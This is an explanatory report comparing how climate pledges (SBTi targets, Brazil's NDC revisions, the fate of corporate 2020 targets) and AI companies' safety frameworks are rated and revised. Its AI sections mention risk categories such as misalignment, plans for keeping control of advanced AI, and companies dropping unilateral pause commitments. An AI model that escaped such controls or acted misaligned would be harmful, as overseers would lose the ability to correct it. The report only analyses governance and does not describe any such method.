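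The sectoral method is meant to solve this problem, but it doesn't help much in the short term. In the example it required nearly equal cuts of 23 and 20 percent, because the companies converge on a value near zero. If the final value were exactly zero and market shares stayed the same, the formula would require the same percentage cut from every company.

SBTi (2026) also argues, in its announcement of the April 2026 change, that the method rewards early action because it takes a company's progress so far into account. This is true for companies that keep an old base year. Suppose two companies each emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020, all in Scope 1. By 2025 one has cut its emissions to 80,000 and the other has let them grow to 110,000. With a 2020 base year, both have to reach 58,000 by 2030, so the second company has to cut more than twice as much from 2025 to 2030.

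Version 2.0 largely removes this advantage by requiring a recent base year. Each company would cut 4 percent a year from its 2025 level, so by 2030 the first would have to reach 64,000 tonnes and the second 88,000. For the second company, the new base year works much like a reset, although SBTi describes it as "a continuation, not a reset".

Equal percentage cuts are practical because a software company and a hotel chain have no common unit of output, and nobody has worked out a fair carbon budget for each. With equal cuts, SBTi needs only a company's own emissions data and a net zero date. It therefore avoids the arguments about fairness that divide analysts of national targets, but it treats current emissions as a fair starting point.

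Some of the new alignment targets avoid the problem by requiring every company to reach the same level by a given year, wherever it starts. This is easier when the target is a share, such as the percentage of low-carbon steel a company buys, because the same figure can apply to large and small companies.

### Who writes the rules and who sells the checks?

SBTi is a charity that writes the standard and owns SBTi Services, which charges companies to check their targets against it. A more lenient standard could bring in more customers, and the April 2026 change may do so. Erin Williamson of the consultancy Trio told Trellis that five to ten companies she works with had recently abandoned the process because the required cuts were too steep, and that the change "reopens the conversation" for companies like these.

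The main safeguard is that different people write the standard and apply it. The charity's staff draft the standard with groups of outside experts and consult the public. A Technical Council, which SBTi describes as independent, then has to approve the text before the charity's board can adopt it. For Version 2.0, the council approved the text on 8 May 2026 and the board adopted it on 21 May. SBTi Services applies the finished standard. Independent auditors hired by the companies check the emissions data.

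This separation makes it harder for a validator to bend the rules for one customer. It does less to reduce the incentive to loosen the rules for everyone, because the charity still owns the business and benefits if more companies take part. The Technical Council also approved the April change, as an urgent revision. There were good reasons to replace a rule that required cuts of 10.5 percent a year, so the approval doesn't show that money influenced the decision. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was made to fix a bad rule or to attract more companies.

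Version 2.0 refers throughout to "SBTi-recognized" validation bodies, which allows for bodies other than SBTi Services. Using independent firms would weaken the link between the standard and the fees, but companies might choose the most lenient one. Foundation funding, which the Net Zero Tracker relies on, would avoid both problems, but it would be expensive for a service that checks thousands of companies in detail.

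The most serious dispute about SBTi's independence was over carbon credits. In April 2024 its board announced that companies would be able to use environmental certificates, including carbon credits, against their Scope 3 emissions. Many staff members objected that the board had bypassed the technical process. They called on the board to withdraw the statement and on the chief executive to resign. Within days the board said that the existing standard had not changed and that any revision would follow the normal procedure.

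If credits counted toward targets, a company that had to cut its Scope 3 emissions by 250,000 tonnes a year could buy credits at $5 a tonne and meet its target for $1.25 million a year, without changing its products or suppliers. Supporters of credits argue that companies have little control over Scope 3 emissions and that the money could pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere. Those are reasonable arguments for buying credits, but they don't justify counting them as cuts in the company's own emissions, especially when the benefits of many credits have been overstated.

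Version 2.0 mostly follows the staff's position. Credits do not count towards targets, and companies that buy them can get only the separate recognition for ongoing emissions. But it keeps part of the board's idea in a narrower form. A company that cannot get low-carbon steel from its own suppliers may, under certain conditions, buy a certificate for low-carbon steel that someone else uses. It must report this separately and can claim only to have contributed to change in the wider system, not to have reduced its own emissions. SBTi's review in March 2025 had found "limited consensus" on whether such certificates can support claims about emissions.

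## How are AI companies' commitments rated today?

SBTi can reject a company's target as too small because it has an emissions pathway to compare the target with. Raters of AI companies have no such pathway, so they have judged each company against the wording of its own pledges, risk management in older industries, or what a panel of experts considers adequate.

Companies' scores depend heavily on the criteria used. In 2023 a group of 15 researchers scored companies on 42 safety policies that the British government had recommended, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the results. The best company met 82 percent of the policies. In a later rating, based partly on practices from aviation and nuclear power, the highest score was 34 percent.

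### Did companies do what they promised?

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators, each quoting the commitments' text, and checked all 16 signatories against them. For the commitment to protect model weights, for example, they used three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

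A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues ignored press reports and leaks, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. They call this substantial agreement, though two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team discussed the combinations on which the two scorers disagreed.

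OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). The average was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got nothing and the average was 17 percent. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores support the lower figure.)

Four of the indicators concern ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images, and many companies passed them because they made no models that generate audio or images. A text-only company that met 13 of the 30 indicators, including these four, would score 43 percent. Without those four, it would score 35 percent (9 of 26).

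The scores also show very little about depth, or how much the commitments required companies to change. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but companies advertise their models' abilities anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, those companies scored high partly because they had little to change.

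The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether the 16 companies that signed the commitments in Seoul had published adequate safety frameworks by the deadline of 10 February 2025. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among the ten that did not fully comply.

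The Midas Project also gave letter grades. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Even full compliance earned no more than a B-, apparently because the grades also covered the quality of the frameworks, and the project found the risk thresholds vague at every company. A grade that combines compliance and ambition is hard to interpret, so the separate count of companies that complied is more useful.

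### Grading the frameworks

A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework is weak. In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric that grades the content of these frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria. They did not grade any companies.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes a simpler approach and lists which elements appear in each of 12 frameworks. All 12 cover accountability and how the company will update the framework. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. The list quickly shows what is missing from a framework but does not grade how firm or detailed each promise is.

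In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored the same 12 companies' frameworks in much more detail, using 65 criteria. They think that broad criteria in earlier rubrics, such as "robustness", leave companies unsure what to do. Their own criteria name specific practices, taken from a risk management framework that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking, as well as newer practices in AI.

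The criteria fall into four groups, and each group counts for a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** what level of risk it accepts and how it measures whether a model exceeds it
- **Risk treatment:** how it secures its models, prevents misuse and checks that its safeguards work
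- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells the public

One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent because it describes a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role, and the median score was zero.

A score of 0 on a criterion means the framework doesn't mention it, and 100 means it could hardly be better. The scores allowed in between are 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. This difference could also matter legally, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. It is not yet clear what counts as a violation.

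| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
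| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Similar totals can hide opposite weaknesses, as with the Climate Action Tracker's ratings of Norway and Ethiopia. The overall scores of Microsoft and xAI are only two points apart, but Microsoft is weak on identifying risks and fairly strong on treating them, while xAI is the reverse.

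The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that a young industry will naturally do badly against industries with decades of practice. But some gaps are serious even allowing for this. No company scored above 10 percent for looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and none reached 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance.

The scores measure what a framework contains, not whether it works or whether the company follows it. A company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them.

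SaferAI also discloses a possible conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The scorers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table shows the peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get if it copied the best practice found at any company on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues calculate it by taking the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights.

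Suppose there are only three companies and three criteria of equal weight.

| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Company C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Internal audit | 10% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Conditions for halting development | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Average | 45% | 25% | 17% | 58% |

In this example, the peer ceiling is 58 percent, well above company A's 45 percent, because company B scores higher than A on audits. In the real ratings, the ceiling is 54 percent, which is three times the median score. Anthropic's score is a little under two thirds of that ceiling.

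The ceiling makes it harder for a company to object that a standard is unrealistic, since some competitor has already adopted each practice. It also helps explain why scores are low. In governance, the ceiling is 75 percent and the median is 20 percent, so good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, even a company that copied the best existing practices would score only 39 percent, so the industry probably needs new methods there.

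The peer ceiling doesn't measure how much safety is enough, because the best practice in an industry may still be poor. At least one company was willing to write down each promise, but nobody has shown that a single company could keep them all at once, and a small developer might not be able to afford to.

The ceiling is also sensitive to scoring mistakes. If the scorers are too generous to one company on one criterion, that company's average barely changes, but the error may directly raise the ceiling. Scoring a company too harshly matters less, since another company often has a score nearly as high. The ceiling is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, and more so as the number of companies grows.

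Another problem is that the benchmark changes when the leading companies' scores change. If company A dropped its risk executive, the highest score on that criterion would fall from 75 to 25 percent, and the ceiling would fall from 58 to 42 percent. Company B would then rise from 43 to 60 percent of the ceiling without having done anything.

### How a panel turns evidence into a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers much more than frameworks. The summer edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from whistleblower protection to how models perform on safety tests.

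The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from company documents, academic research and the press. They also survey the companies about matters that are rarely public, and five of the nine companies responded for this edition. The staff arrange the evidence in grading sheets and give them to seven outside experts in AI research and governance, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Evidence collection for this edition ended on 3 June 2026.

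Each expert grades only the areas that match their expertise. They give each company one letter grade per area, based on an absolute standard rather than a comparison with the other companies, and decide how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, averages the experts' grades for each area, and then averages the six area scores.

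| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including plans for keeping control of it. It is the industry's weakest area. (Z.ai is the company formerly called Zhipu.)

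The numbers are more informative than the letters. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, and the institute seems to round down, as the Climate Action Tracker does. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. xAI's F was only 0.05 short of a D-. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since the previous edition may therefore reflect a very small change in its score. (One line of the institute's text still gives it a C+.)

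Experts who have designed tests for dangerous abilities can often tell a serious test from a superficial one, which a checklist can't easily do. The panel can also consider how the parts of a company's safety work fit together. For example, reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, which makes the group's existence less reassuring.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot retrace how the evidence led to a grade. Suppose three experts give one company a B-, a C and a D in one area, and give another company two Cs and a C-. Both average 1.9, but the experts disagree sharply only about the first. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers would see no difference between the two. The experts may also weigh the same indicators quite differently. Publishing the range of grades would show how much the experts disagreed without identifying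 anyone.

The average across areas also hides differences between them. Journalist Nihal Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) points out that Anthropic leads the index even though reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a girls' school in Iran. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify that individual models are safe to use.

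### Why do Meta and Google DeepMind change places?

Meta's position relative to Google DeepMind varies by rating. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies' safety practices until September 2025. The table uses its scores as reported by Stelling and colleagues.

| Rating | What it covers | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments, evidence to the end of 2024 | 67% | 77% (Google as a whole) |
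| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the frameworks, 2025 | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Broader safety practices, 2025 | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute | Frameworks and five other areas, evidence to June 2026 | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) |

Most of the difference between Meta's scores of 67 percent and 21 percent comes from the standard each study applies. Wang and colleagues give full credit for an action that meets a loosely worded promise. For instance, Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Stelling and colleagues give full credit only for an exemplary practice described in detail.

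Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in only one rating because the ratings cover different things. Meta's framework has the best description of how its models could lead to catastrophe, and it describes monitoring after release in some detail. Google DeepMind's framework contains more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". But Google DeepMind does better when raters also consider safety research and the tests companies have run. In the Future of Life Institute index, it gets a C+ for risk assessment, while Meta gets a D+.

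Meta's lead on frameworks is also too small to mean much. Raising a company's score from 25 to 50 percent on one criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to its total, so two or three such judgements could reverse the order.

Ratings can go out of date because companies keep revising their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34 percent for the framework it published in May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026. *Silent Revision* (2026) uses a newer method to look for revisions that companies did not disclose. It sorts the individual commitments in each framework into categories, such as what will trigger a test and what a bad result obliges the company to do.

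These ratings are also less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, although its own panel does the grading. If SaferAI overlooked an important practice, it would probably be missing from both ratings.

### Does missing evidence mean failure?

These ratings, like the Net Zero Tracker's, generally give no credit for good practice that a company keeps secret. This is most troubling for the security of model weights, since publishing the details of a security system may help thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments.

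They reply that companies that make high-profile public promises and say they support transparency should expect the public to check. They add that every indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without putting their weights at risk. Stelling and colleagues similarly answer that they chose practices they believe companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

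These replies justify low scores for public accountability, but they don't show that the 17 percent for model weights measures how secure the weights are. A zero can mean that the researchers found no evidence or that the evidence they found was insufficient, and reporting the two separately would help.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Companies can fill the gaps by answering its survey, but four declined. Its reviewers disagreed about what to conclude from missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either.

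Silence may be especially misleading for Chinese companies. They face more binding rules and make fewer voluntary promises, so they may have less reason to publish a framework. The institute now gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules and lets them decide how much allowance to make. This seems reasonable, but it adds another judgement that readers can't see.

### Is the panel biased?

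Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

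Those two indicators probably have little effect on the overall grade. They are two of the ten indicators in one of six areas, so they would make up a thirtieth of the grade if reviewers weighted all the indicators equally. That could change a company's score by at most 0.13 points on the four-point scale, which would be enough to give OpenAI a C+ but not to give Mistral a passing grade.

The institute says it chose reviewers who had relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a reviewer with no financial interest may still have strong views about how dangerous AI is. Reviewers who expect catastrophe will want more from a safety plan than other reviewers will.

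The panel's ranking seems more trustworthy than its grades. Wang and colleagues, who worked at universities and used a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, found the same top three companies, but with OpenAI first. Someone who thinks the panel is too pessimistic could therefore accept that Anthropic does more than Meta but still think Anthropic deserves better than a C+.

### Do the ratings penalise open models?

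Mistral came last in the index. It told Axios that the approach penalises companies like itself that release their model weights. It argued that releasing weights lets customers build in the safety controls they need, and that independently scrutinised open models are a check on the power of a few companies that decide in private what is safe.

The complaint is partly right. One indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights. The index does give credit for supporting outside safety research, including through access to models, but none of its indicators covers the concentration of power.

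Releasing open models explains only a small part of Mistral's result. A company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul, and answer a survey. Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek have also released open models, and all scored higher.

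## What happens to pledges after they are rated?

A government or company that gets a bad grade can promise more, do more, or make its promise easier to keep. Raters mainly want it to do more. Most of the evidence on how governments and companies respond comes from climate pledges, and it suggests that scrutiny changes what they promise more easily than what they do.

### An experiment with poker chips

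The effect of the Paris Agreement's reviews on real countries is hard to isolate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested pledge reviews in a laboratory with 195 German students in groups of five. Each player got 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Above 50, every chip lowered the chance of this loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips.

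The black chips represent cheap emissions cuts and the red chips expensive ones. Each group has only 25 black chips, so it cannot avoid the loss without giving up red ones. Above 50 chips, one more red chip gives each player €0.05 directly and another €0.40 by lowering the chance of losing €20. The group gains €2.25 in total, but the player who gives up the chip pays €1 and gets back only €0.45.

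Each group first chose a collective target. Each player then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two stages. The targets and pledges weren't binding, and everyone could see what the others had done. Some groups played without a review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect payoffs.

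Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when the review came after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose somewhat in all three versions with a review, but contributions did not rise significantly when the review came early or halfway through. When it came at the end, groups contributed 19 percent more than groups without a review, which cut the average chance of the loss from 84 to 62 percent. But a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine even if reviews had no effect.

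The effect weakened at each step from target to pledge to contribution. When a group's target was 10 chips higher, players pledged about 2 chips more each, and each extra chip pledged was associated with only about 0.3 more chips contributed. Ambitious pledges also helped indirectly, because players who expected more from the others contributed more themselves.

With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on contributions. The players were also students who played for small sums and could see exactly what everyone gave, while governments answer to voters and often dispute what counts as a contribution. We can therefore infer little about Paris from the size of the effects, but the gap between pledges and actions is plausible there too.

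Players also graded differently depending on when the review took place. Right after the pledges, they gave better grades to those who had pledged more, since they had nothing else to judge. At the end, they gave worse grades to those who had pledged more than others but contributed the same amount. A rater who grades only new promises also has nothing else to judge, and may reward a bold pledge that its maker will not keep.

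### Would validated companies have cut their emissions anyway?

Companies with validated targets often cut their emissions faster than others. SBTi's *The impact of setting science-based targets on businesses* cites several studies that found this, and reports that 86 percent of companies said setting targets sped up their decarbonisation. But companies choose whether to seek validation, and those already cutting emissions have the least to fear from it.

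Companies with validated targets may cut their emissions faster than other companies for reasons unrelated to validation. Suppose they cut emissions by 18 percent in the five years after validation, while other companies cut theirs by 8 percent. If the first group had also cut 10 percentage points more than the second in the five years before, validation may have added nothing.

Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025), in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, tried to correct for this by matching companies that adopted validated targets with similar companies that did not. They found that large, profitable companies with good environmental scores were more likely to adopt a target, and high emitters were less likely to. In the simplest comparison, emissions were about 10 percent lower after adoption than they would otherwise have been. When they also accounted for changes in each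 company's size, profits and environmental score, the estimate fell to about 8.5 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

In that last result, the estimate shrank only a little and barely missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and matching companies another way made it significant again. The bigger problem is that most of the companies adopted their targets in 2020 or 2021, too recently to show much effect. The only large effect appeared five years after adoption and came from six companies. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that companies met many validated targets within the year of approval. In those cases, SBTi may mostly have certified cuts that had already happened.

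*Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) examined net zero targets whether or not anyone had validated them. After a company adopted a target, its emissions tended to fall relative to those of similar companies, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change. Companies that already managed climate issues well were more likely to adopt a target. Within an industry, each additional good practice, such as giving the board responsibility for climate change, was associated with a 2.7 percentage point higher chance of adopting a target the next year. Some of the more demanding practices improved around the time of adoption, but often began to do so shortly beforehand, so the pledge looks like one step in a change already under way.

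*The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* (Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu, 2026) reports causal evidence that validated targets reduce emissions, while other studies find little effect. Most of these results are consistent with a modest effect that takes several years to appear.

Even a clear effect wouldn't show that validation mattered, because a company with a validated target has also set the target, announced it and probably assigned staff to it. To isolate the effect of validation, researchers would have to compare such companies with others that set equally demanding targets but didn't have them validated.

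### What became of the targets for 2020?

Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, who work at American business schools, followed 1,041 companies that had reported targets for 2020 to CDP, the disclosure platform, to see what happened when the targets fell due. The rest of this table comes from the main results, as reported in Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

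| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | about 630 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 31% |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it or moved it to a later date. Columbia News Service gives the example of Finnair, which promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17 percent between 2013 and 2020. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention that target but contained new ones for 2025 and 2045.

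Jiang, Kim and Lu could estimate the outcome for 117 of the vanished targets, all for absolute emissions, and found that 63 percent of these companies would have missed them. If the same share of all 320 failed, about 200 more companies missed their targets without saying so, and the success rate would be about 72 percent, compared with 88 percent among the companies that reported an outcome. Targets were also unusually easy to meet in 2020 because the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions.

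Jiang, Kim and Lu searched two business news databases for coverage of the missed targets and found it for only three of the 88 companies that admitted missing them. They could not name the companies whose targets had disappeared, because their data agreement with CDP forbade it. Companies therefore took a small risk of bad publicity by reporting a failure and almost none by quietly dropping a target.

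Investors do seem to notice when a company makes a new promise. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards. They fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently have some idea which pledges will cost money. A company that wants public credit without upsetting its shareholders therefore has a reason to stay vague.

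NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* argues that the current system "rewards ambition over action". The 2020 targets support this complaint, at least for a period when few raters tracked targets through to their end dates.

### The same percentage of a larger number

A pledge can become much weaker without any change in its headline figure. In 2015 Brazil promised to cut its emissions to 43 percent below the 2005 level by 2030, and in December 2020 it confirmed the same percentage. Between those dates, government scientists improved their method for estimating emissions from land use, and the estimate for 2005 rose by a third, so the same percentage cut allowed more emissions in 2030.

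| Brazil's pledge | Estimated emissions in 2005 (billion tonnes) | Promised cut by 2030 | Emissions allowed in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.1 | 43% | 1.2 |
| 2020 update | 2.8 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 2023 revision | 2.56 | 53.1% | 1.2 |

Brazil would have had to promise a 57 percent cut to keep its old limit of 1.2 billion tonnes. Rainforest Foundation Norway's *Brazil increases emission allowance in new climate plan* says that many observers at first believed the country had simply reconfirmed its commitment. The earlier plan had also stated the targets in tonnes, but the new one left out those figures, which would have exposed the change.

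Correcting the estimate of Brazil's 2005 emissions was reasonable, but Climate Action Tracker's *CAT Climate Target Update Tracker* points out that only the estimate of past emissions had changed, which was no reason to allow more in future. It calculated that the update allowed over 400 million tonnes more in 2030. Climate Action Tracker (2021) then lowered Brazil's fair share rating by two categories, from "Insufficient" to "Critically insufficient", citing the higher emissions.

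In 2023 Brazil went back to its original limits. It also made the figures in tonnes decisive, so that another revision of the 2005 estimate would not loosen the target. According to Política por Inteiro's *Brazil sets absolute emissions targets in revised NDC* (2023), this is in line with what the group had proposed. Outside analysts may therefore have influenced the design, but Brazil's new president might have restored the limits without them. The raters certainly made the weakening visible.

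### Commitments marked as removed

SBTi's dashboard shows some abandoned promises. A company that announces that it will set a target has 24 months to submit one. SBTi used to delete companies that missed this deadline from the dashboard, but in early 2023 it began to mark them "commitment removed" instead, and in March 2024 it extended this to net zero commitments. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* reports that SBTi removed the net zero commitments of 239 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble.

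A company that loses its net zero commitment status with the Science Based Targets initiative has not necessarily changed its plans. Microsoft's *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) states that the company's own goals, including becoming carbon negative by 2030, had not changed, and that it still had a validated near-term target. Nearly 60 percent of the 239 affected companies had such a target, which leaves about 100 with neither a validated near-term target nor a live commitment to set a net zero target.

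Some withdrawals are good news. Net Zero Tracker argued in December 2024 that many companies were retracting carbon neutrality claims they could not support. A rater who treats every withdrawal as backsliding would discourage companies from correcting false claims. But silently deleting pledges, as companies used to do, was worse than withdrawing them openly, because nobody could ask a company what had happened to its promise.

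### Does scrutiny deter pledges?

A company can avoid breaking a pledge by never making one. In a submission to the UN climate secretariat, Net Zero Tracker warned that "lopsided scrutiny" of those already acting could discourage others that are about to start. It recommended drawing attention to the thousands of large companies, cities and regions with no net zero commitment.

This worry is reasonable, but the submission does not measure how many pledges scrutiny has deterred. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players who expected a review at the end had a reason to pledge less, because a high pledge earned them a worse grade if they did not deliver. They still pledged more than players without a review. The experiment does not settle whether scrutiny deters pledges, because every player had to pledge, while a real company can stay silent.

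AI raters differ in how they treat companies that have not published a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had published one, so a company without one avoided a low score. The Future of Life Institute also grades Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which have not published frameworks, and marks them down for it. This approach gives companies less reason to avoid publishing one.

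### Rewritten AI frameworks

AI companies revise their frameworks often. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's framework, published in February and August 2025, and versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside tests of safeguards | Commits to external red-teaming | "May" give vetted red teams unredacted publications |
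| xAI: law enforcement | Will notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind: threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantially faster progress, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: oversight | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

Like Brazil's update, these changes seem to keep the commitment but remove the details needed to check it. If a new model made AI research three times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, an outsider could say the model had passed the threshold in Google DeepMind's earlier version. Under the later version, the company could compare against a different period.

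Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it base deployment decisions partly on how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But it also means that a company can justify lower standards by pointing to a competitor's.

Neither company gave clear reasons for these changes, although signatories to the Seoul commitments promised to explain revisions publicly. Stelling and colleagues allow that a company might have improved its internal practice while simplifying the public text, or learned that its original threshold was a poor one. Google DeepMind's framework has also expanded in other respects, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with new coverage of manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But outsiders cannot tell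 which explanation is right without a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

### Promises to pause

The most important revisions concern what a company will do if it cannot make a model safe. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

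Anthropic gave the fullest explanation. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company removed the unilateral commitment in version 3.0 and gave three main reasons in its announcement of the new policy (Anthropic, 2026).

First, Anthropic's capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials have also given unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Second, Anthropic had hoped that evidence from its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments have moved slowly. Third, one company may be unable to provide the safeguards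 that the most capable models would need. The announcement quotes a RAND report that says protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

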